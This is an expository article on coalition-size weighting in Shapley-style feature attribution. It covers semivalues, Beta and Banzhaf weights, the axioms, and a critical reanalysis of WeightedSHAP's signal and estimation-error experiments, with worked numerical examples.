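# Choosing coalition-size weights in Shapley-style attribution: signal and estimation error

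## Marginal contributions, coalition sizes and the weights that combine them

Feature attribution measures how much each input, or feature, of a predictive model contributed to a particular output. For example, a lender's model might use an applicant's income, age and existing debt to predict the probability of default, and an attribution method would give each of those features a number for that applicant. Many attribution methods come from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together. These methods treat features as players, evaluate the model with only some features known, and score a feature by how much the output changes when it is added to the known ones.

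The Shapley value is the best known of these scores. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s as a way to divide a joint gain, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built it into a machine-learning method called SHAP in 2017. What a feature adds often depends on how many other features it joins, but the Shapley value gives every group size the same weight. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, proposed letting the weights differ by size, because contributions at some sizes may be more informative about a prediction than others, and some are harder to estimate.

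### The value function

Write $x$ for the input to explain, $f$ for the model and $d$ for the number of features. A coalition $S$ is a set of features that count as known when someone evaluates the model, and a value function $v$ assigns a number to every coalition. Kwon and Zou use

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

where $X$ is a random input from the data distribution and $x_S$ is the part of $x$ that belongs to $S$. In words, $v(S)$ is the average prediction over inputs that agree with $x$ on the features in $S$, minus the average prediction over all inputs. With nothing known, $v$ is 0. With everything known it equals $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, the whole distance between this prediction and the average one.

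Most models need a complete input, so some rule has to fill in the absent features. The formula above averages over their conditional distribution given the known ones. The other common rule takes their values from a fixed reference point, called a baseline. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) use this rule in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, where $v(S)$ is the model's prediction on an input that takes its values from $x$ for the features in $S$ and from the baseline for the rest. They prefer the baseline because it takes less computation and, in their view, gives scores that are easier to interpret.

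The two rules can disagree about the same model. Suppose $f(x) = x_1$, so the model ignores feature 2, and let both features be standard normal with correlation 0.6. The input to explain is (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), knowing only feature 2 leaves the prediction at 0, so feature 2 contributes nothing. With conditional averaging, knowing that feature 2 equals 1 raises the expected prediction from 0 to 0.6, because the features are correlated. Feature 2 then contributes 0.6 by itself and nothing once feature 1 is known. Both answers are valid because the baseline rule measures how the model uses a feature, while the conditional rule measures what the feature reveals about the model's output.

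The way absent features are handled also determines whether coalition size matters. In a linear model with absent features set to a baseline, a feature adds the same amount to every coalition, so every weighting of the sizes gives the same score. With conditional averaging, correlations between features break that equality, even for a linear model.

### Marginal contributions by size

There are $\binom{d-1}{j-1}$ coalitions made up of $j-1$ features other than $i$. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ at size $j$ is the average, over those coalitions, of what $i$ adds:

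$$\Delta_j(i) = \frac{1}{\binom{d-1}{j-1}} \sum_{S \not\ni i,\; |S| = j-1} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big].$$

$\Delta_1$ is the value of the feature alone, and $\Delta_d$ is its leave-one-out contribution, the change in $v$ when one removes the feature from the full set.

For example, suppose a game has three features, with $v(1) = 4$, $v(2) = 3$, $v(3) = 0$, $v(12) = 5$, $v(13) = 4$, $v(23) = 5$ and $v(123) = 7$, where $v(12)$ is the value of the coalition of features 1 and 2, and the empty coalition has value 0. Feature 1 adds 4 alone. It adds 5 − 3 = 2 when it joins feature 2 and 4 − 0 = 4 when it joins feature 3, an average of 3. It adds 7 − 5 = 2 when it joins both. Its average marginal contributions to coalitions of size 0, 1 and 2 are therefore (4, 3, 2). The same arithmetic gives (3, 3, 3) for feature 2 and (0, 1, 2) for feature 3.

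Feature 1's average contribution shrinks as coalitions grow because it overlaps with feature 2. Separately they are worth 4 and 3, but together they are worth only 5. Feature 3 has no value alone, but adding it to feature 2 raises the value from 3 to 5. Feature 2's average contribution is the same at every coalition size, but its individual contributions vary. At size 2, it adds 1 when joined with feature 1 and 5 when joined with feature 3.

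The Shapley value is the plain average of the marginal contributions, $\frac{1}{d}\sum_j \Delta_j(i)$. A semivalue is a weighted average,

$$\phi_w(i) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j \, \Delta_j(i), \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j = 1,$$

and the numbers $w_1, \dots, w_d$ are its size weights. In the three-feature game six choices of weights give these scores:

| Weights | $(w_1, w_2, w_3)$ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
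|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alone | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Beta(2,1) | (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | 3.33 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Shapley, or Beta(1,1) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Beta(1,2) | (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | 2.67 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Leave-one-out | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Every row uses the same model and input. The Shapley value gives features 1 and 2 equal scores. Any weighting that favours small coalitions ranks feature 1 higher, and any that favours large ones ranks feature 2 higher, because feature 1's score minus feature 2's is exactly $w_1 - w_3$.

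### Beta weights, Banzhaf weights and the distribution behind them

Equal weight on sizes is a different thing from equal weight on coalitions. With 100 features there is one coalition of no other features and there are about $5 \times 10^{28}$ coalitions of 49 others. The Shapley value gives each of those two groups a total weight of 1/100, so a single coalition in the large group hardly counts. Banzhaf weights treat every coalition alike. As Witter and colleagues set out, each one gets $1/2^{d-1}$, which makes the size weights

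$$w_j = \binom{d-1}{j-1} \Big/ 2^{\,d-1}.$$

The middle sizes then get most of the weight. With 100 features, the two central sizes get about 8 per cent each, and the smallest and largest sizes get almost none.

Beta weights offer a dial between the ends. Kwon and Zou introduced them for scoring training data, in a companion paper, Kwon and Zou (2022), in *Beta Shapley*, and then carried them over to features. The formula is

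$$w_j = \binom{d-1}{j-1} \frac{B(j+\beta-1,\; d-j+\alpha)}{B(\alpha, \beta)},$$

where $B$ is the Beta function, $B(a,b) = \Gamma(a)\Gamma(b)/\Gamma(a+b)$, and $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. Raising $\alpha$ favours small coalitions and raising $\beta$ large ones. Beta(1,1) is the Shapley value, and Beta(1, $\beta$) approaches leave-one-out as $\beta$ grows. For Beta(1,2) the formula reduces to $w_j = 2j/(d(d+1))$, so the weights rise in proportion to size. The same parameters can mean a strong tilt or a mild one in absolute terms: Beta(1,2) gives the leave-one-out contribution half of all the weight with three features, and about 2 per cent with 100, where the Shapley value would give it 1 per cent.

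All of these schemes are instances of one construction. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1981, asked what a scoring rule looks like if it has to cover games with any finite number of players. They proved that each such semivalue corresponds to exactly one probability distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. With $\xi$ for that distribution, the size weights are

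$$w_j = \binom{d-1}{j-1} \int_0^1 t^{\,j-1} (1-t)^{d-j} \, d\xi(t).$$

The formula describes a procedure. Draw a number $t$ from $\xi$. Let each of the other features into the coalition independently with probability $t$, and record what feature $i$ adds to the result. The average of that record over many repetitions is the semivalue. If $t$ is uniform, every coalition size is equally likely and the outcome is the Shapley value. If $t$ is always 1/2, each feature enters on a fair coin toss, which gives Banzhaf. A $t$ fixed at 1 gives leave-one-out, and a $t$ fixed at 0 gives the feature alone. Beta weights come from a density proportional to $t^{\beta-1}(1-t)^{\alpha-1}$. (The parameters sit the other way round from the textbook Beta distribution, which is an easy thing to trip over when reading code.)

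The condition "any finite number of players" matters. Dubey and colleagues show that, for a fixed set of features, every choice of non-negative weights that sum to 1 gives a semivalue, including (0, 1, 0) for three features. But no distribution on [0, 1] produces (0, 1, 0), because the middle weight would be an average of $2t(1-t)$, which never exceeds 1/2.

The obstacle appears when someone adds a fourth feature that doesn't affect $v$. Each old coalition splits into two, one with the new feature and one without, and their weights must add up to the old weight to keep the other features' scores the same. Under (0, 1, 0), the empty coalition and the coalition of both other features had weight 0, so the coalitions they split into must also have weight 0. Those coalitions contain 0, 1, 2 and 3 others, and because weights depend only on size, every size must have weight 0. For a model with a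 fixed list of inputs, the restriction doesn't apply and a user may pick any weights. It matters when the number of players changes, as it does when the players are training examples and the data set grows.

### What the axioms require

The Shapley value is well regarded in large part because it is provably the only score that satisfies four axioms, which Kwon and Zou state as follows. Linearity requires that the scores for a weighted combination of two value functions be the same combination of the two sets of scores, so averaging two models averages their attributions. The null-player axiom requires that a feature which adds the same amount $c$ to every coalition score $c$, so a feature that never adds anything scores 0. Symmetry requires that each feature keep its score when the features are renamed. Efficiency requires that the scores sum to the value of $v$ on the full set of features.

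Sources group the axioms differently. Shapley's own version, reproduced in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, has three axioms, and its efficiency axiom applies to any set of features that carries the entire value of the game. This stronger form already implies that a feature with no effect scores 0. Dropping efficiency while keeping the null-player condition therefore requires stating the two separately, as the list of four does.

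Linearity and the null-player axiom force the score to be a weighted sum of the differences $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, with weights that sum to one. Symmetry makes the weight of a coalition depend only on its size. These three axioms do not determine the signs of the weights. Kwon and Zou define semivalues by the three axioms, which would allow size weights such as (1, 1, −1). In a game where only the full set has any value, those weights would score every feature at −1, although no feature ever lowers $v$. Dubey and colleagues exclude such cases by adding a monotonicity axiom, which requires that no player's score be negative if adding players never reduces the value.

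Efficiency is what then singles out equal weights, but the three-feature game cannot show why. Every row of the table above sums to 7, the value of the full set, whatever the weights. The reason is a general identity. If $\bar v_j$ is the average value of all coalitions with $j$ members, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \Delta_j(i) = d \, (\bar v_j - \bar v_{j-1}).$$

In the three-feature game these averages are 0, 7/3, 14/3 and 7. They happen to rise in equal steps, so the marginal contributions sum to 7 at every size and every weighting gives the correct total.

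Threshold games show that efficiency requires equal weights. Dubey and colleagues use such a game in their proof. A coalition is worth 1 if it has more than $k$ members and 0 otherwise, so a feature adds 1 when it joins exactly $k$ others and 0 otherwise. Then $\Delta_{k+1} = 1$ for every feature, all the other marginal contributions are 0, and each feature scores $w_{k+1}$. The scores add up to $d \, w_{k+1}$ and the full set is worth 1, so efficiency requires $w_{k+1} = 1/d$. Since $k$ can be any number from 0 to $d-1$, every weight must equal $1/d$.

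In their course slides *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use an extreme case to motivate the subject. If the full set of players has value 1 and every smaller set has value 0, each player's leave-one-out contribution is 1. The players cannot all receive that amount, because the total to divide is only 1.

The converse also holds. If we add the features one at a time in random order, their increments always sum to the final value. Each feature is equally likely to come first, second or last, so its average increment is the unweighted average of its $\Delta_j$.

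### Whether a ranking needs efficiency

Game theorists had their own reasons to drop the efficiency axiom. Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, distinguishes two uses of a value. One is to divide the proceeds of a game equitably, where efficiency is natural because the shares must add up to the total proceeds. The other is to help a player judge what taking part in the game is worth to him. Dubey and colleagues had this second use in mind, which does not require the players' prospects to add up to a fixed sum.

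Kwon and Zou argue that ranking features does not require efficiency, the property that the scores sum to the prediction. Multiplying all Shapley values by 10 breaks efficiency but leaves the features in the same order, which is all that someone who only wants to know which features matter most needs. Kwon and Zou make the same argument about training data in *Beta Shapley*.

The argument is correct, and it removes the uniqueness theorem as a defence of equal weights in ranking problems. But the example gives no reason to prefer a different order, because the rescaled scores rank the features exactly as the Shapley value does. The rescaled scores are also not a semivalue, since a feature that adds $c$ to every coalition it joins now scores $10c$, which violates the null-player axiom. And the three-feature game has weightings that put feature 1 first, weightings that put feature 2 first and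 weightings that tie them, all with scores that sum to 7, so having the right sum is no reason to prefer one of those orders over another.

Dropping efficiency permits other weights but does not determine which to use. Choosing among them requires an outside standard for a good ranking and evidence about which coalition sizes meet it. Kwon and Zou first present a simulation in which the largest coalitions carried the most signal.

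Kwon and Zou point out in *Beta Shapley* that two semivalues whose scores have the same sum in every game must be identical. This follows from the identity above, because the sums in the threshold games determine the weights one by one. So a user who wants the scores to break down the prediction, with so many points from income and so many from debt, can use only one semivalue, the Shapley value. One could divide another semivalue's scores by their sum and multiply by the total, provided the sum is not 0, but the divisor would depend on the value function, so the scores would no longer be linear in it.

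### Sampling error and value-function error

All the scores so far use exact marginal contributions, which cannot be obtained for most real models. Sampling error comes from evaluating only a random selection of the coalitions of a given size. In the three-feature game, someone who draws a single coalition to estimate $\Delta_2$ for feature 2 gets 1 or 5 and never the true 3. With independent draws, as Witter and colleagues note, the standard deviation of the estimate falls with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many. Value-function error is error in $v(S)$ itself, so further draws do not remove it. It arises, for instance, when the conditional averages are unknown. Kwon and Zou estimate them with a surrogate model, a second model trained to predict $v(S)$ for any coalition, and compute all their differences from its output. Suppose a surrogate returned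 6 instead of 5 for $v(23)$ and got every other value right. Feature 1 would lose one point at size 3, where its marginal contribution rests on one difference, and features 2 and 3 would each gain half a point at size 2, where theirs average two. The Shapley scores would move from (3, 3, 1) to about (2.67, 3.17, 1.17), and feature 2 would rank above feature 1 even if all eight coalitions were evaluated.

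## One hundred correlated features: why the largest coalitions looked most informative

Kwon and Zou base their case for unequal weights on a simulation in which a formula gives every $\Delta_j$ exactly, so the rankings contain neither sampling error nor value-function error. Each data point has 100 standard normal features, and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, which is 0.2 in one version of the simulation and 0.6 in the other. Only the first 20 features affect the outcome, with coefficients that fall in equal steps from 1 to 0.81, and the outcome also contains normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. Kwon and Zou fitted a linear model to 10,000 points, then ranked the features of each of 100 new points by $\Delta_1$, by the Shapley value and by $\Delta_{100}$.

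### Scoring a ranking by how fast it recovers the prediction

To compare the rankings, Kwon and Zou ask how close someone could get to the prediction by knowing only the features at the top of the list. Let $I(k)$ be the set of the $k$ features with the largest scores in absolute value. The area under the prediction recovery error curve, or AUP, is

$$\mathrm{AUP}(\phi; x, f) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \Big| f(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_{I(k)} = x_{I(k)}\big] \Big|.$$

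Each term is the gap between $v$ for the full set and $v(I(k))$. Lower totals are better, and the term for $k = d$ is always 0. In the three-feature game above, the order 1, 2, 3 recovers 4 and then 5 of the 7 points, so the gaps are 3 and 2 and the AUP is 5. The insertion and deletion scores common for decision trees and images use the model's output instead of this gap.

At both correlations, the error fell fastest under the ranking by $\Delta_{100}$, more slowly under the Shapley ranking and most slowly under the ranking by $\Delta_1$. The distance between $\Delta_{100}$ and the Shapley value was larger at $\rho = 0.6$. In this simulation, the exact contributions at one coalition size carry more "signal" than those at another if ranking the features by them gives a lower AUP.

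### How a feature borrows credit from the others

The formula behind the simulation shows why the sizes differ. When all pairs of features have correlation $\rho$, the best guess for an unknown feature is the sum of the $s$ known ones times

$$c_s = \frac{\rho}{1 + \rho(s-1)}.$$

With one known feature the guess is simply $\rho$ times its value. Writing $\beta_k$ for the model's coefficients, the value of a coalition $S$ with $s$ members is

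$$v(S) = \sum_{k \in S} \beta_k x_k + c_s \Big(\sum_{k \in S} x_k\Big)\Big(\sum_{k \notin S} \beta_k\Big).$$

The left-hand part is the effect of the known features through their own coefficients, and the right-hand part is what they reveal about the unknown ones. Now let $A$ be the sum of the values of all features other than $i$, and $B$ the sum of their coefficients. Averaging over coalitions, Kwon and Zou obtain a result that one can write as

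$$\Delta_j(i) = \beta_i x_i + \frac{d-j}{d-1}\, c_j\, x_i B - \frac{j-1}{d-1}\, c_{j-1}\, \beta_i A - \frac{(j-1)(d-j)}{(d-1)(d-2)}\,(c_{j-1} - c_j)\Big(AB - \sum_{k \ne i} \beta_k x_k\Big).$$

The feature's own effect, $\beta_i x_i$, is the same at every coalition size. The term with $x_i B$ is credit for the effects of features still absent, because learning $x_i$ changes the best guess for each of them and moves the expected prediction in proportion to their coefficients. This term shrinks as fewer features remain absent. The term with $\beta_i A$ subtracts the part of the feature's own effect that could already be predicted from the features in the coalition. The last term, which is 0 at the smallest and largest coalition sizes, corrects for each known value having less weight in the guesses once another feature joins.

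At the two ends the formula becomes short:

$$\Delta_1(i) = x_i(\beta_i + \rho B), \qquad \Delta_d(i) = \beta_i\,(x_i - c_{d-1}A).$$

Here $c_{d-1}A$ is the expected value of $x_i$ given the other features. The leave-one-out contribution is the coefficient times the difference between $x_i$ and this expected value, so it is 0 whenever the coefficient is 0. The contribution of the feature alone can be nonzero even then. If $\rho = 0$, every $c_s$ is 0 and the contribution is $\beta_i x_i$ at every coalition size. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari et al., 2026) proves the corresponding result for linear models with any independent Gaussian features, and shows that under correlation a feature's Shapley value depends on the values of all the others.

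In the simulation the true coefficients sum to 18.1, so there is a lot of credit to borrow. The table compares a feature whose coefficient is 1 with a feature that has no effect. It gives the number by which each score multiplies the feature's own value $x_i$, calculated from the formula with the true coefficients. (With 10,000 training points the fitted coefficients are typically within about 0.03 of these.)

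| Score | Coefficient 1, $\rho = 0.2$ | No effect, $\rho = 0.2$ | Coefficient 1, $\rho = 0.6$ | No effect, $\rho = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_1$ | 4.42 | 3.62 | 11.26 | 10.86 |
| Shapley | 1.39 | 0.41 | 1.60 | 0.63 |
| $\Delta_{100}$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At $\rho = 0.6$, a feature's score on its own, $\Delta_1$, comes almost entirely from its correlation with the other features, whether or not the model uses it. Ranking by $\Delta_1$ is therefore close to ranking by the size of $x_i$, even though 80 of the 100 features have no effect on the prediction. The Shapley value averages away most of this contribution, but an unused feature with a large value can still outrank a used one with a moderate value. Leave-one-out ranks nearly all of the 20 used features first. Once those are known, the prediction is almost fully determined, whatever the values of the other 80.

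Ranking by $\Delta_1$ also tends to reveal an unrepresentative set of values. If the 100 features of an input at $\rho = 0.6$ average 0.5, the prediction should be about 9, but the ten largest features will average about 1.6. Someone who knows only those ten would expect the remaining features to lie near 1.5 and would predict roughly 27. Someone who knows none of the features would predict 0, which is a smaller error. Leave-one-out instead favours features that are surprising in either direction, so high and low values tend to offset each other.

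Whether borrowed credit is a fault depends on what the scores are for. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health-survey data without using body mass index, but Shapley values with conditional averaging gave body mass index some borrowed credit. Such credit misleads a loan applicant who wants to know how to change a lender's decision. It was useful in a second experiment, which simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model. A sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional Shapley values can credit the dropped genes, so they recovered more of the 40 than a version that gave unused features no credit.

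### Two features: a win by definition

Kwon and Zou also examine the case of two features, where the best order can be determined for every input. They use the models $1.5x_1 + x_2$ and $0.5x_1 + x_2$ with the same two correlations, and map the inputs for which the Shapley value ranks the less influential feature first. Such inputs exist for all four combinations of model and correlation, and they occupy a larger region when the correlation is higher.

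For an example from that region, let $f(x) = 1.5x_1 + x_2$, $\rho = 0.6$ and $x = (1, -1.6)$. The prediction is −0.1 and the average prediction is 0. Feature 1 alone has value $1 \times (1.5 + 0.6) = 2.10$, and feature 2 alone has value $-1.6 \times (1 + 0.9) = -3.04$. The other scores follow by subtraction and averaging.

| Score | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_1$ | 2.10 | −3.04 | Feature 2 |
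| Shapley | 2.52 | −2.62 | Feature 2 |
| $\Delta_2$ | 2.94 | −2.20 | Feature 1 |

When only feature 1 is known, the expected prediction is 2.10, which is 2.20 away from −0.1. When only feature 2 is known, it is −3.04, which is 2.94 away. Feature 1 should therefore come first according to AUP, and only $\Delta_2$ ranks it first.

The errors 2.20 and 2.94 equal the leave-one-out contributions with the features swapped, because the error from knowing only feature 1 is $|v(12) - v(1)|$, and $v(12) - v(1)$ is what feature 2 adds to feature 1. So with two features, AUP is the absolute leave-one-out contribution of whichever feature comes last. Ranking by $|\Delta_2|$ puts the feature with the smaller contribution last, which minimizes AUP for any model and any data. The two-feature maps are therefore not evidence that large coalitions are more informative in a sense independent of AUP.

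The disagreement also comes entirely from ignoring signs. Subtracting feature 2's score from feature 1's gives $v(1) - v(2)$ at size 1, and at size 2 it gives

$$[v(12) - v(2)] - [v(12) - v(1)] = v(1) - v(2).$$

Every semivalue is a weighted average of the scores at the two coalition sizes, so feature 1's score exceeds feature 2's by 5.14 under every weighting. All weightings would therefore agree if the features were ranked from most positive to most negative. But AUP ranks by absolute value, and feature 1 has the larger absolute score exactly when the sum of the two scores is positive.

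By efficiency, the two features' Shapley values sum to the value of the full set, −0.1, so feature 2 ranks first. Their leave-one-out contributions sum to 0.74, so feature 1 ranks first. The Shapley order of two features can therefore depend on whether the prediction is slightly above or slightly below average. For the model $1.5x_1 + x_2$, the Shapley and leave-one-out orders differ on about 2.5 per cent of inputs at $\rho = 0.2$ and about 9 per cent at $\rho = 0.6$. For $0.5x_1 + x_2$, they differ on about 4 and 13 per cent.

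### How much of the advantage is built in with 100 features

With more than two features, the identity covers only one term of the score, the one at $k = d - 1$. There, only the lowest-ranked feature is missing, and the gap is that feature's $|\Delta_d|$. Ranking by $|\Delta_d|$ minimizes this term, but with 100 features the score has up to 99 non-zero terms, and the identity does not cover the other 98.

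The three-feature game shows that leave-one-out can give a worse order than other weightings. The leave-one-out contributions are 2, 3 and 2, so feature 2 comes first, and the AUP is 6 whichever of features 1 and 3 comes next. The order 1, 2, 3 has an AUP of 5, the lowest and therefore best of all six orders. Both $\Delta_1$ and Beta(2,1), which favour small coalitions, produce that order.

So the result with 100 features is partly an empirical finding, but the linear model gives leave-one-out a further advantage. For any linear model, the gap after $k$ features is

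$$\Big|\sum_{i \notin I(k)} \beta_i \big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i \mid X_{I(k)} = x_{I(k)}]\big)\Big|.$$

Each missing feature contributes to the gap its coefficient times the part of its value that the known features fail to predict. This term has the same form as $\Delta_d$, but the prediction uses fewer features. A missing feature with coefficient 0 adds nothing. A score that assigns zero to unused features therefore suits AUP well in a model where 80 of 100 features are unused, even near the top of the list, where the two-feature identity does not apply.

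*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain when this would carry over to other models. Li and colleagues study the inclusion AUC, which adds up the values $v(I(k))$. If no coalition is worth more than the full set, the order with the highest inclusion AUC also has the lowest AUP. They show that each semivalue gives the best possible order for a simplified version of $v$ in which every feature adds a fixed amount. This version is the closest fit to $v$ under weights that depend on coalition size. As those weights approach leave-one-out, the fit comes to depend only on coalitions that lack a single feature, whereas AUP uses one coalition of every size. Leave-one-out does well if the fit near the full set also holds for smaller coalitions.

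They also prove that with three or more players, the Shapley values alone do not determine the best order, because games with identical Shapley values can have different best orders. In one of their examples, the Shapley order is the best possible for each of two four-player games and the worst possible for their sum.

Interactions between features can also favour large coalitions, an effect that a linear simulation cannot show. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome is the product of two independent features, $Z$ and $W$, plus noise, and a third feature is a proxy for $Z$, with correlation $\rho$. The value function is the reduction in average squared prediction error rather than the change in a single prediction. Each feature is worth 0 alone, because knowing any one of them does not change the average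 of the product. The leave-one-out contributions are $1 - \rho^2$ for $Z$, 1 for $W$ and 0 for the proxy, so in this example large coalitions identify the two features that matter, which small coalitions miss.

### When features duplicate each other

The same expression $1 - \rho^2$ shows the main weakness of leave-one-out. As the proxy becomes a better copy of $Z$, the contribution of $Z$ falls towards 0, even though the outcome depends on $Z$ as much as before. If two features carry the same information, removing either one changes nothing because the other is still there.

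For linear models, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) show in *Feature Importance* that the squared leave-one-out contribution, averaged over the population, equals $\beta_i^2$ times the variance of feature $i$ that the other features leave unexplained. In the simulation with 100 features, about 81 per cent of each feature's variance is unexplained at $\rho = 0.2$ and 40 per cent at $\rho = 0.6$. The share at $\rho = 0.6$ would stay near 40 per cent even with thousands of features, because equally correlated features share only one common component and the rest of each feature's variance is independent of the others. Kwon and Zou therefore tested leave-one-out on data with substantial correlation but no near-duplicates. If two features had a correlation of 0.99 with each other and none with the remaining features, only 2 per cent of each one's variance would be unexplained.

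A small example shows the effect on AUP. Let features 1 and 2 be exact copies, let feature 3 be independent of them, and let the model be $3x_1 + x_3$, where every feature equals 1 and has an average of 0. Either copy alone is worth 3, and so are both together. Feature 3 is worth 1, and the full set is worth 4. The leave-one-out contributions are 0, 0 and 1. They put feature 3 first, which leaves a gap of 3 and gives an AUP of 3. The Shapley values are 1.5, 1.5 and 1, which put the copies first and give an AUP of 2. The best order takes one copy, then feature 3, then the other copy, for an AUP of 1. No size weights can produce that order, because the copies have the same contributions at every size and must get equal scores.

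The problem is milder when the copies are imperfect. *TempShap* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, tested two equally noisy copies of a signal alongside six features of pure noise. Leave-one-out credited the pair with about half of its joint value. The pair got some credit because two noisy copies are more informative than one. When the planted correlation was only 0.20, leave-one-out and the Shapley-based method gave indistinguishable results.

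Shapley values split credit among copies of a feature, but each copy's share still falls as the number of copies grows. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider $d$ perfectly dependent features of which the outcome uses only one, with coefficient $\beta$ and unit variance. Leave-one-out gives that feature 0, and the Shapley value gives it $\beta^2/d$, which is close to 0 when $d$ is large. If the outcome uses the other features instead, the unused one still receives positive Shapley credit. They conclude that correlation distorts both measures and recommend dividing the leave-one-out value by the part of the feature's variance that the other features don't explain, which restores $\beta^2$ in a linear model. With exact copies, both quantities are 0, so the corrected value is undefined. Their earlier paper, *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), calls estimating the importance of a single feature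 in a perfectly correlated set "an impossible inferential task".

The dilution also appears in practice. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) added up to 100 redundant copies per group of features to malware data. Credit moved from the originals to the copies while the predictions stayed the same, and in some groups the originals lost more than 80 per cent of their attribution.

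A leave-one-out contribution of 0 can still be the right answer when the question is whether a feature adds anything to the others. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) uses a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and only $X_3$ influences the outcome. With explained variance as the value, the Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, while the leave-one-out contributions are 0, 0 and 1. Someone who already records $X_3$ can drop the other two. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen accordingly recommend leave-one-out for deciding whether an additional measurement is worth collecting, the value of a feature alone for screening cheap measurements or finding substitutes, and the Shapley value for dividing credit among several measurements of the same thing.

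Near-duplicates also make leave-one-out sensitive to errors in $v$. In the pair with correlation 0.99, a feature with coefficient 1 has leave-one-out contributions with a standard deviation of only 0.14, so an error of that size could reverse a contribution's sign or change the feature's rank. Zheng and Raskutti warn that leave-one-out methods can become unstable when features depend strongly on one another. The comparison with 100 features avoided such errors by using the exact formula, but when Kwon and Zou estimated the same contributions, their estimate of $\Delta_{100}$ was the least accurate.

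## The same hundred features estimated: where the error arises and what averaging does

Kwon and Zou then repeated the experiment without the formula. They took $v(S)$ from a surrogate model, drew random orders of the features to estimate each $\Delta_j$, and compared the estimates with the exact values. At both correlations the relative error was largest at $\Delta_{100}$, the contribution that had given the best ranking when it was exact. For $\rho = 0.6$ they report these averages over the 100 test inputs, with standard errors:

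| Score | AUP | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_{100}$ | 1.49 ± 0.06 | 9.23 ± 0.02 |
| Shapley | 1.65 ± 0.08 | 6.16 ± 0.04 |
| Chosen weighting | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 7.90 ± 0.11 |

The chosen weighting is the candidate with the lowest AUP, and the candidates include the other two scores, so it necessarily ranks first in that column. Its estimation error is more informative, and falls between those of the other two. Kwon and Zou conclude that equal weights reduce the error but lose too much signal, while a well-chosen average keeps most of the signal and has less error than $\Delta_{100}$.

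The AUP advantage of $\Delta_{100}$ over the Shapley value is less certain. The difference of 0.16 is about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the two averages as independent. They come from the same inputs, so a paired comparison could be more decisive, but the table doesn't include one.

The AUPs are also too small to be the sums in the definition. Knowing one feature chosen at random leaves an average gap of about 7, so 99 such gaps cannot add up to 1.49. They are probably averages over $k$. On that scale, a rough calculation from the exact formula gives about 0.7 for the true $\Delta_{100}$ ranking and about 1.8 for a random order. If so, estimation removed most of $\Delta_{100}$'s advantage over a random order.

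### A measure that magnifies small contributions

For a true value $A$ and an estimate $B$, the relative difference is

$$\frac{|A - B|}{\max(|A|, |B|)}.$$

Kwon and Zou chose this error measure because dividing by the true value alone becomes unstable when that value is tiny. The error is 0.1 if the true value is 10 and the estimate is 9. It is 1 whenever the estimate is 0 and the true value is not, and it never exceeds 2.

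An error of 9.23 must therefore combine many features, by a rule that Kwon and Zou do not state. The calculations below assume that it is the square root of the summed squared relative differences, which is more plausible than a plain sum. Under this assumption, 9.23 corresponds to a typical relative difference of 0.92 per feature, and an estimate of 0 for every feature would score exactly 10. If the error were a plain sum over the 100 features, the average relative difference would be only 0.09. A feature with no effect typically has a true $\Delta_{100}$ of about 0.02, which comes from noise in the fitted coefficients, so the surrogate would have to estimate such contributions to within about 0.002, even though the predictions have a standard deviation of 14.

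The measure reacts very differently to the same mistake at different coalition sizes. Suppose the estimate is too high by 0.1:

| Contribution | Typical true value | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_1$, any feature | 11 | 0.01 |
| $\Delta_{100}$, feature the model uses | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| $\Delta_{100}$, feature with no effect | 0.02 | 0.83 |

With 20 used features and 80 unused ones, these errors at $\Delta_{100}$ combine to about 7.5, almost all of it from the unused features. The ranking would be affected much less, because 0.67 is still far above 0.12.

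*SurrogateSHAP* (2026), a paper on crediting the contributors of training data for image generators, uses a measure that avoids this. It divides the length of the whole error vector by the length of the true attribution vector, so features with near-zero attributions have little influence. The errors in the example would score 0.39, compared with 1 for estimating every feature as 0.

The measure also favours the Shapley value over $\Delta_{100}$. The credit that unused features receive from other features harms the Shapley ranking, but it also raises the true values, which makes the same absolute error look smaller. Part of the fall from 9.23 to 6.16 may therefore come from these larger values rather than better estimates.

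### No sampling error at either end

Kwon and Zou call $\Delta_{100}$ the most unstable contribution, but this instability is not Monte Carlo noise from sampling coalitions, because only one coalition contains all 99 other features. The empty coalition is also the only one of its size, while every size in between has at least 99 coalitions.

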